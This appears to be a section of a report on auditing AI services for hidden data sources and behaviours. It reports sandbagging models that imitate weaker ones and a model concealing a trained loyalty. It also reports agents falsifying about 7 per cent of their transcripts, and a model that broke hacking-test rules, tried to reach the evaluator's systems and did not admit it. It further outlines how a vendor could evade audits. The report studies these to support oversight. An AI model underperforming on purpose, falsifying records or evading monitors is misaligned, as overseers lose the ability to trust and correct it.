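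Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ranked the methods differently. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly in certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones but couldn't do so reliably. Methods based only on answers failed because the underperforming models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, were more promising, but they could give wrong results because of behaviours the first team had trained into the models.

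### From hidden knowledge to hidden sources

The models in these experiments hid knowledge or habits stored in their weights, whereas an undisclosed source is outside the weights. An auditor can therefore invent a fact, put it in one place and ask the model for it. An investigator looking for a secret loyalty has no such test and has to infer the loyalty from how the model behaves.

However, the software around the model may hide the source. One AuditBench behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. Chat alone rarely revealed this. When the investigator had tools to make the model write users' messages, some of those messages came from imaginary Anthropic staff. With these tools, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions with weaker training against confession. If a vendor's software switched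 off a search tool for known auditors, the model would never have learned that rule, so it couldn't reveal it this way.

The most directly applicable finding is that a large model can follow an instruction to conceal something without any detectable change in its other answers. Snapchat's chatbot had a similar instruction about the user's location. The percentages don't apply here, because naming a trained behaviour is a different task from detecting a search tool.

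### Channels with nothing to ask about

Knowledge tests can detect only information the model receives. If the hospital's assistant sent a copy of every question to an advertising company, its answers wouldn't change, so no quiz could reveal the leak. The leak isn't strictly an undisclosed source, but it may use the same hidden network connection and could matter more to the hospital's patients.

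Other sources do affect the answers but supply no facts that an auditor could check. A product might receive a daily list of brands to recommend, an estimate of how much each customer is willing to pay, or advice from a second model on how to improve a draft. An auditor could notice that the answers differ from a reference model's, or that two customers' accounts get different recommendations for the same request, but couldn't tell what caused the difference.

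An audit that finds nothing also doesn't rule out a source that went unused during the audit. The model might use the source only for a rare subject or a single customer, or the source might start working a month later.

### When two services give the same answers

Any test that uses only outputs also has a mathematical limit. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of everything the auditor could record if the service doesn't have the source, and P₁ the distribution if it does. This includes response times and token counts if the auditor records them. Any test amounts to choosing a set A of results that raise an alarm. The test's false positive rate is P₀(A) and its power is P₁(A).

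If the two distributions are identical, P₁(A) equals P₀(A) for every set A, so a test that flags 5 per cent of services without the source will also flag exactly 5 per cent of those with it. Asking more questions or analysing the answers better can't help. Cai and colleagues similarly define an honest provider as one whose answers to every prompt have the same distribution as those of the model it advertises.

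Sources that make only a small difference are subject to a related limit. Suppose a source runs at random on a share a of requests and leaves all other requests unchanged. In an audit of n requests, the probability that it never runs is (1 − a)ⁿ, and in that case the results look just like those of an honest service. Therefore

power − false positive rate ≤ 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If the source runs on one request in 1,000 and the auditor sends 100, the chance that it runs at least once is about 9.5 per cent. A test with a 5 per cent false positive rate can then detect the source at most 14.5 per cent of the time. Even a perfect canary can't exceed this limit, because a source that doesn't run can't return the canary.

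A source that never changes the outputs still matters to a hospital worried about where its patients' data go. An evaluator who cares only about a test score can ignore it, because it can't improve the score.

### Evidence from inside the system

To settle what the answers can't, somebody has to look at the system itself.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who has to provide it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
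| Network logs | Which addresses the product contacted, when, and how much data it sent | Whoever runs the servers or their network | Encryption hides the content, and an approved address may pass data on |
| Tool and retrieval logs | The searches behind an answer and the text they returned | The provider | The provider can leave entries out |
| Configuration records | Which tools, stores and prompts were switched on, and when | The provider | They describe the intended system, which may differ from the one that ran |
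| Monitoring of the isolation boundary | Attempts to get out of a closed test environment | The evaluator or the company hosting the test | It misses routes that nobody is watching |
| Secure hardware | Which software and weights were running | The provider, using suitable processors | The auditor has to trust the hardware maker and inspect the software |
| Model internals | Whether answers tend to draw on the prompt or on memory | The provider, unless the weights are public | The methods are still experimental |

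A complete network log can show that the product made no outside connections during the logged period, which its answers can't show. If the hospital runs the product on its own servers, it can collect the log itself. If the vendor runs the product, the hospital needs the vendor's permission or a contract that gives it access. Even a complete log doesn't rule out a document store on the same machine, so the auditor needs the configuration records too.

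Secure hardware reduces the need to trust the provider. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can issue a signed record of the software and weights loaded into it. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA processor with and without this protection. The protection reduced the text produced per second by less than 3 per cent with 64 requests at a time, and by about 15 per cent with one. The signed record identifies the software, but somebody still has to read that software to find out whether it can call a search engine.

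Evaluators usually check transcripts of a model's actions first, but these are weaker evidence when the model could have altered them or left important steps out of its written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, reports that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts its researchers evaluated. The researchers could establish this only because OpenAI let them work on its premises and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

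Written reasoning can also be incomplete without any tampering. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined sometimes tried to break the rules of its hacking tests. The models often didn't mention this in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. During one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. Because such alerts don't depend on the model's own account, Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to record boundary monitoring separately from their review of transcripts.

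Inspecting a model's internals can show how it used the information it had. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to tell whether three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had taken a name from the prompt or from memory. When a model could produce a name from memory, the researchers removed every mention of it from the prompt, so that the model had to use memory. When it couldn't, they left the name in. The best probe had an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain only part of the result.

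An auditor could use such a probe to look for answers that came from the prompt but aren't in the declared prompt. But a provider willing to give an auditor access to the model's internals could more easily show them the full prompt. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) also cautions that its internal measure reveals differences between groups of answers but can't certify the source of any single answer.

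Research on internals also helps to explain how far a model's own account of its sources can be trusted. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a short document and a question, then asked them whether each answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed its reply about the source. The researchers then replaced the stored internal state from the question and answer with the state from another run, which had the same question and answer but a different document. Every reply about the source changed to match the other run.

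The replies therefore depended on what happened inside the model as it answered. The researchers don't claim such replies are generally accurate, though. Their experiments also show that someone with access to the model's internals can reverse its reply about the source without changing the answer itself.

### Why tests from outside are still useful

Most of this evidence requires the provider's cooperation, which outside auditors seldom get. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that external auditors generally have only black-box access to models before release. Outside tests cost little, and other people can run and repeat them without anyone's permission. Lau and colleagues similarly say their membership test makes it easier for third parties to check commercial services, although it can't prove that a developer used particular data.

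Such a test can also disprove a vendor's claim. If a product sold as offline repeatedly gives random facts from new web pages, and the auditor has ruled out leaks, the vendor's denial doesn't explain the answers. The result gives a customer or regulator a specific reason to demand the logs. To avoid detection, the vendor has to recognise every test or keep the source's information out of every answer, while the auditor may need only a few successes.

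Outside tests can also check the inside evidence. Suppose a vendor's network log shows no outside connections on a certain afternoon, but the product correctly gave a beacon value published that afternoon, and nobody had put the value in the prompt. Then either the log is incomplete or the value arrived by a route the log doesn't cover.
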